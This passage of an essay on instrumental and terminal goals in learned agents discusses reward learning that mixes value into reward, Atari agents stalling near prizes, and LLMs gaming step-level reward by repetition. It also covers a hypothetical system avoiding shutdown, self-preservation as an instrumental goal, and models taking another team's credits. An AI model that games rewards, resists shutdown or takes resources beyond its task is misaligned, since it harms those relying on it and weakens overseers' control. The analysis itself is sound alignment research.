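Marklund and colleagues define conflation as mixing a state's value into its reward. If *r* is the true reward and *V* the value under the best policy, the mistaken reward is

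(1 − β)*r* + β*V*

where β, the *degree of conflation*, is above 0 and at most 1. Adding a constant to this reward or multiplying it by a positive number makes no difference, because neither changes which policy is best. Without discounting, the total future reward would be infinite, so *V* counts only how far each reward is above or below the long-run average of 0.19. It includes the state's own reward. If we set the common state's value to 0, the costly state has a value of 18.63 and the best-paid state 19.81. The costly state is worth so much because it is one step from the payment of 20.

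| Degree of conflation | Reward in the costly state | Reward in the best-paid state | Average for always moving | Average for staying in the costly state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true reward) | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 1 (value only) | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.38 | 18.63 |

The agent switches from the best policy to the worst when β passes about 0.06. The switch generally comes at roughly ε + 1/*M*, so the tolerable amount of conflation shrinks as the payment becomes larger and rarer. This is the idea behind the paper's Theorem 1, which holds for any degree of conflation, however small. If *M* is large enough and ε small enough, any policy that maximises a reward with at least that much conflation earns a true reward of −1 per step.

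A bigger prize makes the mistake worse because it raises the value of the state next to the prize. An agent that stays in that state collects a fraction of the prize at every step, while an agent that keeps moving collects the whole prize only once in about a hundred steps.

### Where this could happen

Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for these three states, but they expect similar trouble in environments with two properties:

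- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder leading to a key that it needed to complete the level. It could complete the level only once, because that ended the game, but it could stand on the top rung indefinitely. In another game, *Private Eye*, an agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

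In one treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, a therapist asks the patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer and longer. If an AI therapist's learned reward increased with each short success, the AI could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave.

The same mistake could give a system a reason to avoid shutdown. Marklund and colleagues describe a system whose users want it to shut down, but whose reward also gives credit for steps towards shutting down. It could stay on to keep taking those steps, whereas the usual worry is that an AI will resist being switched off as a means to its other goals. A developer who thought it was staying on only to finish its work might wrongly expect it to stop when the work was done.

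None of these cases measures β. Marklund and colleagues admit that their definition is probably too strict for real systems, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of true reward and value. The Atari agents show that a learned reward can hold an agent at a useful intermediate point, but not how often this happens or whether a very small error would be enough outside the three-state world.

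### Reading a person's means as ends

The standard method for learning a reward from people's choices between short clips of an agent's behaviour assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward.

But people also think about what will happen after the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot that should reach some treasure quickly, with a small penalty for each step. One clip shows it taking a single step to the left, and the other shows two steps along a different route. The first clip has the smaller penalty, but two people who want the same thing and disagree only about the grid can prefer different clips. Someone who thinks the left is a dead end will prefer the second, while someone who thinks the robot will leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will prefer the first.

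Marklund and Van Roy therefore assume that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value they attach to its last state. We can apply this to two one-step clips that start at S. In one the agent picks up the key, and in the other it stays where it is. Neither clip contains any reward. In our example the value is 10 at the key and 9 at the start, so under the usual formula for noisy choices, a person prefers the first clip with probability

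1 / (1 + e^−(10 − 9)) = 73%.

The standard method attributes this preference to reward alone, so it assigns the key a reward 1 higher than the start. Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 2 generalises this. If there are unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state, and these comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. This is complete conflation, with β equal to 1. In the three-state world with ε at 1 in 100, it leads to the worst policy whenever *M* is more than about 1.01. With longer clips, the method learns some mixture of reward and value instead.

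Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting the reward and the person's value function separately. For example, we could compare a clip that ends as soon as the agent has the key with one in which the agent then waits for a step. Both clips end in the same state, so the person's expectations about the future cancel out, leaving only how they rate a step spent just holding the key.

This method can handle mistaken beliefs. If someone wrongly thinks that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, the mistake affects the value function but not the reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if people choose in the way the model describes, the learned reward ranks possible futures as the person would. But the proof depends on an assumption about how people choose, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation can't supply assumptions of this kind. Marklund and colleagues also doubt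 that any method will separate means from ends perfectly, which matters if small errors can be so damaging.

### Could the mistake be harmless?

Rewards for intermediate steps can be harmless, as potential-based shaping shows. Marklund and colleagues offer the three-state world as a counterexample to the hypothesis that a reward learned from people's choices would work in the same way and encourage the agent to do a task as a person would.

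In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) reach a milder conclusion by assuming instead that people judge how well the agent acts, not how good its situation is. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the value of the best action available. At K, opening the chest has an advantage of 0. Waiting for a step reduces the value from 10 to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it has an advantage of −1. If a learner mistakes advantage for reward, the agent loses 1 for every step it waits, so it still opens the chest. Knox and colleagues prove that this mistake leaves the best policies unchanged. They think this helps explain why the standard method works so well in practice even though its assumption about people is wrong.

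Whether taking a means for an end is harmful therefore depends partly on whether people judge a clip by what is likely to follow or by the agent's actions. Both ways of judging lead to the same choices between clips that start in the same state, at least when each action has only one possible result. The choices can differ when the starting states do. Suppose one clip shows an agent idling with the key and another shows an agent idling at the start. Someone who judges by what is likely to follow will clearly prefer the first, while someone who judges the agent's actions will see little difference, because both agents are wasting time.

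The milder conclusion also requires accurate learning. The best action in each state should have an advantage of exactly 0, but a learned estimate may be slightly higher. If these errors add up to a positive reward around a loop, an agent that doesn't discount the future can gain by going round it forever. Knox and colleagues find that the damage depends on the most rewarding loop in the environment.

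They also point out that developers who train chatbots on human preferences usually treat each response as a complete task, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. A model trained this way gets one score for each response and can't get more by prolonging a promising conversation, so it is less exposed to the problem than the agent on the ladder.

The risk returns when developers score every step of a model's reasoning. A score that reflects how likely the reasoning is to reach the right answer is an estimate of value, and adding up these scores treats them as reward. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained on such scores learned to exploit them by repeating themselves. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) also describes reward rising quickly while outputs became repetitive and accuracy fell. In *Reward Modeling from Natural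 Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques learned to repeat the same one, and its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for the final result fell.

These models may have exploited a scoring system that couldn't detect repetition. But even a perfect estimate of value could reward repetition, because repeating a sound step leaves the model about as close to the answer as before and earns a similar score again. One of the remedies in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* fits this explanation. It rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so the intermediate scores cancel and the steps' total reward depends only on the score of the first, however many steps the model writes.

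### Are instrumental goals safer?

There is normally no point in pursuing a means further once it has served its purpose, but an agent that takes the means for an end lacks this limit. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, argue that means have other limits too. They imagine someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done. But while buying cocoa powder, they have to avoid damaging the oven or breaking the eggs, because they will need both for the cake.

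Their second example is a chef who wants only the long-term success of a restaurant. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so it makes sense to look after all the tools and ingredients. Other chefs work at the same restaurant, so this one should also put the eggs where the others will find them. Clean plates and counter space are useful for almost any dish, so this chef has a reason to leave them available, while a chef who wanted only to bake one cake might grab them all.

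Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles *corrigibility*, roughly the property of an AI system that doesn't resist correction or get in the way of the people it works for. They suggest going further and building an AI with no terminal goals. Its goals would all be like the chef's, and it would avoid interfering with anything useful for a wide range of purposes. They present this as a direction for research and have not yet formally defined such a goal.

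We can test the first part of the argument in the key and chest world. Suppose the agent can reach the key in one step by knocking over the chest, which jams it shut, or in two steps by walking round. An agent that wants only the key will knock the chest over. An agent that wants the key for the sake of the chest will walk round without anyone adding a limit on how it gets the key, because walking round is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 from S and a jammed chest is worth nothing.

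If the obstacle is instead someone else's vase, breaking it leaves the agent with a value of 9, while walking round it still gives 8.1. An agent that wants the key only as a means will break the vase, because its plan doesn't need the vase. The limits protect only what serves the agent's own end, so they don't protect a vase whose owner has a different end.

Commenters on the essay similarly objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and that two agents with the same end would have reason to cooperate whether or not we called their goals instrumental. Wentworth and Lorell accept that such a chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. They answer that some things, such as money, are useful for nearly every goal, so an agent that avoids interfering with those things will mostly avoid interfering with other people.

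That answer doesn't protect the vase, or the many other things people care about that have few uses. One commenter noted that a chef's habits do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Another predicted that an agent with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for almost anything. A defender of the idea replied that the agent would do this only where it didn't interfere with other plans, and would make the results available to others. But the agent needs a reason to care about other agents' plans, and wanting something as a means doesn't give it one.

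Other commenters questioned whether the limits would hold even among agents that share an end. A restaurant may have to close for renovation, which disrupts every chef's work for the sake of the restaurant. In a conflict, an agent may have good reason to destroy things useful to its opponent. And an agent powerful enough to succeed alone has little need to leave resources for others.

The office tasks described earlier are another reason not to rely on these limits. Some language models seem to have wanted another team's credits only as a means, but they still left that team short.

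## Does the distinction break down for learned systems?

So far we have assumed that an agent wants the key as a means to the chest, as an end in itself, or as both, and that one of these descriptions is correct even if no experiment can tell us which. Some writers think this assumption is wrong for minds that learned their goals, though they disagree about what should replace it.

### Goals that other goals depend on

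Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues by analogy with evolution. Suppose we sorted a plant's genes into instrumental ones, which help it reproduce, and terminal ones, which reproduction is meant to pass on. The genes for making chlorophyll would look terminal, because they hardly ever change. This classification would even lead to correct predictions. If the plant's purpose were to pass on its chlorophyll genes, we would expect its other genes to evolve in ways that help it do so, and they do.

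But chlorophyll genes aren't the plant's purpose. They came early, and later genes evolved to work with them. A better replacement could spread, but it is hard to find one that doesn't break what now depends on the old genes.

Ngo thinks human values grow in much the same way. A child starts with a few values and finds strategies for satisfying them. Some of these strategies become goals, and the child then finds strategies for achieving those. We can describe the result by saying which goals have power over others and which are easy to replace. On his account, we need to call some goals terminal only when describing people who have reorganised their goals to fit the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals.

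In the key and chest world, if we empty the chest, the value the planner assigns to going to the key falls from 9 to 0. If we instead subtract 2 from the planner's reward for touching the key, it still values an open chest at 10. In Ngo's terms, the chest has power over the key but not the reverse, which is what we meant by calling the key a means. One commenter told Ngo that his account described the same distinction he wanted to replace.

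His description does differ from the usual one when goals depend on each other. Another commenter suggested that some goals matter because of something else, some for their own sake, and some because they vaguely support each other. Suppose someone wants money only for the status it brings, and status only for the money it brings. If each leads to the other after one step and the discount factor is 0.9, the value of money is 0.9 times the value of status, and vice versa. The value of money is then 0.81 times itself, so both values must be zero and a planner would have no reason to pursue either.

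An agent with cached values could keep making the exchanges for a while. Suppose both values start at 9, and after each exchange the agent moves each one a tenth of the way towards its newly calculated value. Both fall by 1% each time, so they take 69 exchanges to halve. If the agent didn't discount the future, the two values could be any number, as long as they were equal. Two goals can therefore sustain each other's value indefinitely in an agent that doesn't discount or has stopped learning. In other agents that estimate value in this way, some of the value has to come from outside the loop.

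Several replies to Ngo defend the usual distinction. One is that beliefs affect instrumental goals but not terminal ones, so someone who eats spinach only for their health has a reason to stop if they learn that it isn't healthy. A goal that rests on a false belief is also mistaken in a way that liking a taste can't be. Ngo can say that this person would replace spinach more easily, but that alone doesn't tell us what they would have to learn to do so.

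People also work for decades in jobs they never come to love, and love other things the first time they try them. If every strategy became a goal after long use, we would expect unloved jobs to be rare. This is a good objection to treating the analogy as a complete account of human values. Some strategies may still become goals, but we would need to know which ones do and why.

Another commenter found that asking "why?" does come to an end. They were writing to finish a comment, and they wanted to finish it because nobody had yet explained the disagreement well. Eventually, the only answer left was that understanding is beautiful. They could have replaced the earlier goals without giving up that last one. But they also said that writing felt like both a means and an end.

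People's actions may be a more reliable guide to their goals than their statements. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky observes that people rarely lose track of their own plans, and don't usually drive to the shop for chocolate if they know it has none, but often become confused when they talk about "goals" in the abstract. If so, their difficulty in sorting their values during a philosophical discussion is weak evidence that the values have no order.

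#### Staff who are hard to dismiss

One reply to Ngo compares a mind to a company whose founders hire people to help them, and those people hire others in turn. The company usually dismisses staff who stop being useful, much as an agent drops a useless subgoal. But some staff become hard to dismiss, and sometimes they push out the founders. The commenter gives the example of someone who has valued honesty since childhood and then takes a job that rewards lying. This person decides that honesty was only a means, and starts deceiving people for the greater good.

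The comparison keeps the distinction between means and ends but lets goals change from one to the other. Ngo argues that just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture, a mind can't create a goal without making it terminal to some extent. A commenter objected that we can often work out what to do directly from a goal we already have. The planner, for example, calculates the value of the key from the prize in the chest and doesn't need a lasting desire for keys. Ngo therefore needs to explain why larger plans are different.

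Limited computing power could be that reason. An agent that can't work through a long plan at every step has to rely on cached values, which can outlast their usefulness. But if limited computing power produces the new goals, we should expect fewer of them in agents that can plan further ahead.

In the office tasks in *Instrumental Choices*, the models took a permitted shortcut when it was useful and almost never otherwise. This seems to be only weak evidence against Ngo's view, because the models' weights didn't change during the tasks, so a subgoal had little chance to become entrenched. A better test would train a model for a long time on tasks in which taking credits is useful, and then make taking them useless.

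A separate reply to Ngo proposes that the real difference is whether one part of a mind manages another. Suppose an agent wants caffeine and sets up a subordinate process to get coffee. The coffee machine is broken, so the agent decides to have tea. The subordinate process should now stop, but if it acted like an independent agent, it would keep pushing for a trip to the coffee shop. Minds that create such processes therefore need ways to restrict them and shut them down. In this account, management is a matter of degree, but most cases probably lie near one end of the scale or the other.

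Wentworth and Lorell's *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* describes a baker who wants cocoa powder only insofar as it helps with the cake. No manager has to restrain this desire, because it depends entirely on the desire for cake. The two accounts make different predictions. If the search for cocoa depends on the desire for cake, it should fade when we weaken that desire. A search for coffee that a manager restrains should get stronger when we weaken the manager.

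#### Testing the gene analogy

Ngo's account would be more informative if it made predictions that the usual one doesn't. It implies that an early goal is hard to replace largely because later goals depend on it. To test this, we could train two groups of agents until they seek chests equally strongly, then teach one group many further skills useful only for opening chests. We would then stop rewarding chests, reward something else, and measure how much training each group needs before it gives up chests. If the extra skills made no difference, that would count against the analogy. Ngo's account would gain support if the group with more skills needed much more training, provided that both groups had opened chests equally often.

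Even then, an agent might not want a hard-to-replace goal for its own sake. A commenter pointed out that competition makes agents' means more alike but leaves their ends freer to vary. Nearly every plan requires the agent to keep running, so self-preservation may be harder to remove than any particular end. By Ngo's measure, self-preservation could look like one of the agent's most basic goals, although an agent of the kind Bostrom describes may place no final value on it.

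Ngo denies that terminal values are a special kind of thing, but his own description preserves most of the distinction between instrumental and terminal values when one goal depends on another and not the reverse. The distinction breaks down only when goals support one another in a loop, or when a goal that began as a means has started to sustain itself.

### Values with no chain of reasons

Shard theory gives a different reason to doubt the distinction. If an agent's values are many learned influences, each active in its own context, then the answers to "why?" need not form a chain. If the agent has separate shards for keys and chests, training strengthened the key shard because keys helped it open chests, but the agent doesn't go to a key in order to open a chest.

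An agent could have hundreds of shards like these. We could call every one of them a terminal value, since none serves another, but we would learn only that the agent has them. There would also be no general answer to how much the agent values keys compared with chests, because it would weigh the two only when a situation activated both shards.

Some human motives seem to fit. A person who wants status may take up a hobby after working out that it will impress people, and drop it when it doesn't. The same desire may have strengthened another person's habit of telling jokes, but they would now keep the habit even if they stopped caring about status.

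This view is easiest to accept for simple agents. Shards can also use a world model, and then they need subgoals. One defender of shard theory uses "value" for an influence on decisions and "goal" for something a plan includes to serve one or more values. For example, an agent with a shard for friendship might have the goal of seeing friends more often. This version keeps the distinction but moves it, so that shards are the ends and the steps in their plans are the means.

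If an agent's attraction to the key changed with the value of the chest in situations unlike any in training, we could count that as evidence against separate shards. For example, the agent might immediately ignore the key when shown that the chest is empty, in a maze where it has never seen an empty chest. A key shard that responds only to the sight of keys couldn't produce that result. If the agent still went to the key, that would be consistent with shard theory, but also with the agent having a cached value or a habit.

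### Would planning create ends?

Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022) accepts that a learned agent may begin as a bundle of context-bound tendencies, but argues that it won't remain one if it becomes good at planning. In his account, training first produces a world model and a set of *heuristics*, each of which recommends an action based on part of the world model. Together the heuristics do much better than chance, but the environment is too complicated for fixed responses alone, so training also produces a *general-purpose search*, which takes a world model and a target and looks for actions that would reach the target.

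Ruthenis thinks training is unlikely to make reward the agent's target, because the agent's heuristics contain knowledge that it can't put into words. An agent that ignored them and relied on its search would do worse at first, and training favours changes that help straight away. So the search initially serves goals set by the heuristics. Meanwhile, the search gets better at working out what the heuristics are for, since that makes their knowledge available for planning.

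A camper hears a crunching noise at night and becomes alert. At first this is only a reaction. If the camper works out that this alertness protects people from being ambushed by animals, they can also look out for movement in the grass, teach their children to be careful, or avoid camping beside a waterfall that would drown out other sounds. Avoiding ambush has then become an explicit goal, and listening for noises is one means to it.

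Ruthenis calls the next stage *value compilation*. The search looks for a single result that several heuristics help to bring about. If it finds one, that result becomes a goal and the intermediate results are no longer valued. In the post's example, a man who grew up rich loved expensive cars and silk pillows as a child. He later concludes that he really values status, and would happily trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, a trade that would have made no sense to him as a child.

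The same account could apply to keys and chests. An agent starts with tendencies to go to keys and to use them on chests. Its search finds that the two together usually lead to an open chest, and the agent adopts open chests as its goal. If it then finds a chest that is already unlocked, it ignores the key. On this account, there may have been no fact about whether the key was a means until the agent made it one by working out what its tendencies had in common.

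#### Several ends can fit the same habits

When heuristics have no common result, the agent has to trade them off according to how strongly each one is active. If one always overrides another, the agent can try to work out what purpose the overridden one served. Ruthenis describes someone whose desire to smoke conflicts with their health. They realize that they smoked to relax and feel cool, and get a stylish fidget toy instead. Ruthenis says that this person would stop smoking if it no longer helped them relax and feel cool, which is effectively an insensitivity test. Many smokers would fail it, because a habit can persist even after someone finds a better way to get what it was for.

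A more serious difficulty is that several ends can fit the same heuristics, as Ruthenis acknowledges. The two tendencies in our example result in an open chest, but also in a used key and a finished level. The agent has to decide which of these outcomes its tendencies were for. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has a similar problem with someone else's behaviour. The agent has an advantage over the observer because it can imagine situations and see how its own heuristics react, but it can still get the answer wrong.

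The order of events also matters, because the same starting tendencies can lead to different values. Suppose someone enjoys looking at spiders, enjoys reading about them, and feels an urge to run when one is near. If they live where spiders are rare, they rarely feel the urge and conclude that they like spiders. If they then move to a country full of spiders, they may decide that they like them from a distance, or learn to suppress the fear. Someone with the same tendencies who had all three reactions from the beginning might conclude only that spiders are interesting but frightening.

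Ends formed in this way can still depend on beliefs. Ruthenis's example is a religious person who stops believing in God. They may remember that faith gave them a higher purpose and a sense of belonging, and look for those elsewhere. This complicates the argument that beliefs affect only instrumental values, because the believer may have treated serving God as an end in itself and still given it up after losing their faith. A defender of the distinction could reply that purpose and belonging were the real ends all along. But Ruthenis's model doesn't require this, because the person may be constructing new ends from old impulses instead of discovering ends they already had.

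Even a skill may count as a weak value in the model. Ruthenis is unsure whether a heuristic for folding blankets is a value, because it looks like knowledge of how to do something rather than a reason to do it. But an agent with many heuristics for winning at chess might reasonably conclude that it values winning. Ruthenis finds no clean way to separate the two cases and ends up treating blanket-folding as a value too weak to have much influence.

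#### Objections to the model

Ruthenis expects values to become more unified for three reasons. An agent whose heuristics take turns controlling it will sometimes work against itself. Going through a long list of special cases is slow. And explicit, general ends are more useful in an unfamiliar place, where the situations that normally trigger the heuristics may never occur.

A commenter who defends shard theory disagreed with much of this. One complaint was that the argument relies too much on what training would favour in general. The commenter asked for concrete cases and found it hard to tell what observations the model predicted.

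The same critic didn't see why the heuristics should lose control of the search. A shard could use a planner as a person uses a map, without the planner changing what the shard values. A shard that valued people would have no reason to support a plan in which people died. Ruthenis worries about such a plan because the search might treat people as only one example of something more abstract and exchange them for another example, as the vain man exchanged his cars.

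The critic also denied that an agent has to pursue a single end to act consistently. An agent might use a utility function as a standard for making trade-offs, such as between eating ice cream and making diamonds when both are possible, without treating everything it does as a means to a high score. *Value Formation* partly allows for this, since the process can end with several separate values. But this leaves open why the planner, and not the shards, would decide what the values are.

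Both sides agree that planning produces means, but they disagree about whether it also changes the ends. We could test this by training agents on the same mazes, varying how far ahead they can plan, and measuring how closely their pursuit of the key follows the value of the chest. Ruthenis's model predicts that better planners will treat the key more consistently as a means. If a capable planner demonstrably knew a key was useless and had every opportunity to reconsider, but still went out of its way to get it, that would be evidence against the model. If good planners gave up useless keys, however, a shard theorist could say that the chest shard was now doing more of the planning.

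Under this model, an agent may therefore start with neither means nor ends and acquire both later by reflecting on its habits. This would also explain why tests on small game-playing agents give such unclear results, without implying that tests on more capable agents will be equally unclear.

### Do means change ends?

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), John Dewey rejected the idea that people first have ends and then look for means. He argued that we form an end while dealing with some need or difficulty, and that we can't judge it sensibly without considering what it would take to reach it. He called such an end an *end-in-view*, an idea of an outcome that guides what we do now. Once we reach that outcome, it becomes one of the conditions for whatever we do next.

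Dewey uses a comic essay by Charles Lamb about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and people find that the meat is delicious. From then on, they burn down a house whenever they want roast pork. The story is absurd because they treat the meat as an end unrelated to how they get it.

Decision theory can explain the absurdity while keeping ends fixed. Suppose a dinner of roast pork is worth 5 to someone and their house is worth 1,000. Burning down the house for dinner leaves them 995 worse off, so they shouldn't do it, even though the pork is still worth 5. They are weighing one end against another, like the man who wouldn't save his sister if it meant destroying the Earth.

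But Dewey thinks that means have drawbacks and also that learning about the means can change what we want as well as what we choose. We could look for this in our agent. Suppose it will give up at most 9 for the key. We make it work very hard for every key for a long time, then remove the extra work and wait until the agent notices. If it will again give up as much as 9, the extra work was only a drawback of getting keys. If it will now give up only 6, although the chest, the prize and its beliefs about them have not changed, the work has changed how much it wants the chest.

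If ends always returned to their old values in such tests, that would count against Dewey's stronger claim. A little evidence from language models already supports the claim. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, models strayed further from an assigned goal after a longer instrumental phase. However, the long series of similar actions may have distracted the models from their instructions rather than changed their goals.

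Training makes Dewey's view more plausible. The same updates to the same weights affect both what a network pursues and how it pursues it, so the network doesn't receive its ends first and then look for means to them. After training, these updates stop, so an agent might form its ends and means together and then act as if the ends were fixed.

Ngo reaches a similar conclusion about people. He thinks that values develop through gaining resources and abilities. Children start with vague values and develop them in ways that are useful to the children. The resulting values can satisfy the original ones while going far beyond them. In the view Ngo associates with Bostrom, by contrast, an agent tends to gain resources for a long time and only later uses them for what it values. For instance, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would first take over as many galaxies as it could.

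The commenter who compared minds to companies agreed that means often turn into ends, but doubted that this was a good thing. A small non-profit research group that becomes a giant corporation may come to care about profits, publicity and beating its rivals. Its founders would have a good reason to press a button that prevented this with no downside and guaranteed that the corporation's resources would eventually go to the original purpose. Agents that understood their own values better might find a way to do the same, so means may turn into ends less often as agents become more capable.

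Another commenter pointed to a case in which the owners of companies regained some control. In the 1970s, economists argued that many managers were running firms for their own comfort instead of for the shareholders. Paying managers in shares was one attempt to direct firms back toward profit. The example doesn't show how minds work, but it suggests that a means can stop serving its end for years and later serve it again.

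Admirers of the philosopher Nick Land argue that an AI that keeps competing and improving itself will come to want intelligence and resources for their own sake, because systems that spend effort on anything else will lose. But competition doesn't distinguish an agent that wants to grow for its own sake from one that wants to grow first and make paperclips later, as long as both are still growing. To tell them apart, we would have to see what they did once growth stopped being useful. If a successful agent then turned to something else, that would suggest it had valued growth as a means.

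On Dewey's view, the distinction is temporary. When a person fetches a key to open a chest, the key is at that moment a means and the chest an end. But Dewey denies that the chest must have had its value before the person considered how to open it, or that it will keep that value afterwards.

### Can a value be partly both?

Aristotle thought that we want some things both for themselves and as means to something else. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that we would choose honour, pleasure and understanding even if nothing came of them, but that we also choose them for the sake of happiness. The first claim amounts to saying that honour would pass a persistence test. He means that we have two reasons to want honour, not that it is halfway between a means and an end.

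Other cases look more like something between instrumental and terminal values. Experienced Go players have a sense of which moves are elegant, and they seem to enjoy elegance for its own sake, but their sense of it changes as they learn which moves win games. A player explaining a move might say both that it was beautiful and that moves like it tend to work.

We can place such cases on a scale by measuring the most an agent will give up for the key. If that amount falls from 9 to 4.5 when we make the chest worthless, half of the key's value to the agent depended on the chest. This share describes the agent's motives, whereas Marklund and colleagues' degree of conflation describes a reward function.

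A result of 4.5 can still mean very different things:

| Why the key has lost half its pull | Most the agent will give up soon after the chest becomes worthless | Most it will give up after hundreds of trips to a worthless chest |
|---|---|---|
| It gets 4.5 for the key and 5 for the chest | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| It wants only the chest, and thinks there is an even chance that the prize is still there | 4.5 | Close to 0 |
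| It has a cached value that falls by a tenth on each trip, and has made seven trips | 4.3 | Close to 0 |
| Keys attract it strongly in half of all mazes and not at all in the others | 9 in some mazes, 0 in others | 9 in some mazes, 0 in others |

Only the first of these agents values the key both for itself and as a means. The agent that is unsure about the prize wants the key purely as a means, and its intermediate figure reflects that uncertainty. In the agent with a cached value, that value is still falling. The last agent averages 4.5 but never acts as if the key were worth 4.5, which fits the idea of a shard that only some mazes activate. The intermediate result in Monster Gridworld was an average over episodes and agents, so any of these kinds of agent, or a mixture of them, could have produced it.

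To tell the cases apart, an experimenter would need separate results for each agent and each maze, and would have to run the test long enough to see whether the figure levels off. As with the other tests, the extra experience can change the agent. But a figure that stayed at 4.5 from the start would be much better evidence of a mixed motive than one that passed through 4.5 on its way to 0.

Even for an agent with a stable mixture, the share depends on how much the chest is worth. Suppose the agent still gets 4.5 for the key, but we increase what it gets for the chest from 5 to 10. It will now give up as much as 4.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 13.5 for the key. If we then make the chest worthless, it will give up only 4.5, so two thirds of the key's value to the agent depended on the chest, instead of half. The agent likes keys as much as before, so the remaining 4.5 is a better measure than the share of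 how much it values the key for itself.

The distinction is also a matter of degree because values can fade at different speeds. If the cached value in the table fell by a thousandth on each trip instead of a tenth, it would still be 8.9 after seven trips and would take about 690 trips to halve. In a test lasting seven trips, the agent would seem to want the key for its own sake. Over several thousand trips, its desire for keys would fade, which would show that the desire had depended on chests all along. Many human tastes may be like this, including the Go player's sense of elegance.

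With trained networks, we also have to say whether we mean the finished network or the network as further training could still change it. For example, a key can count as an end if we consider only the finished network, but as a means if further training would gradually stop the network from pursuing it.

The graded view allows that some values are purely means and others purely ends, but it treats these as the two extremes of a scale and holds that learned values can lie anywhere between them. We could test whether they do by measuring many of an agent's goals in this way, following each until its pull levels off. If nearly all of them lost either almost none of their pull or almost all of it, the old labels would be accurate enough for that agent and the scale would add little. If most lost between a fifth and four fifths, calling them means or ends would leave out what we need to know to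 predict what the agent will do when the chest is empty.
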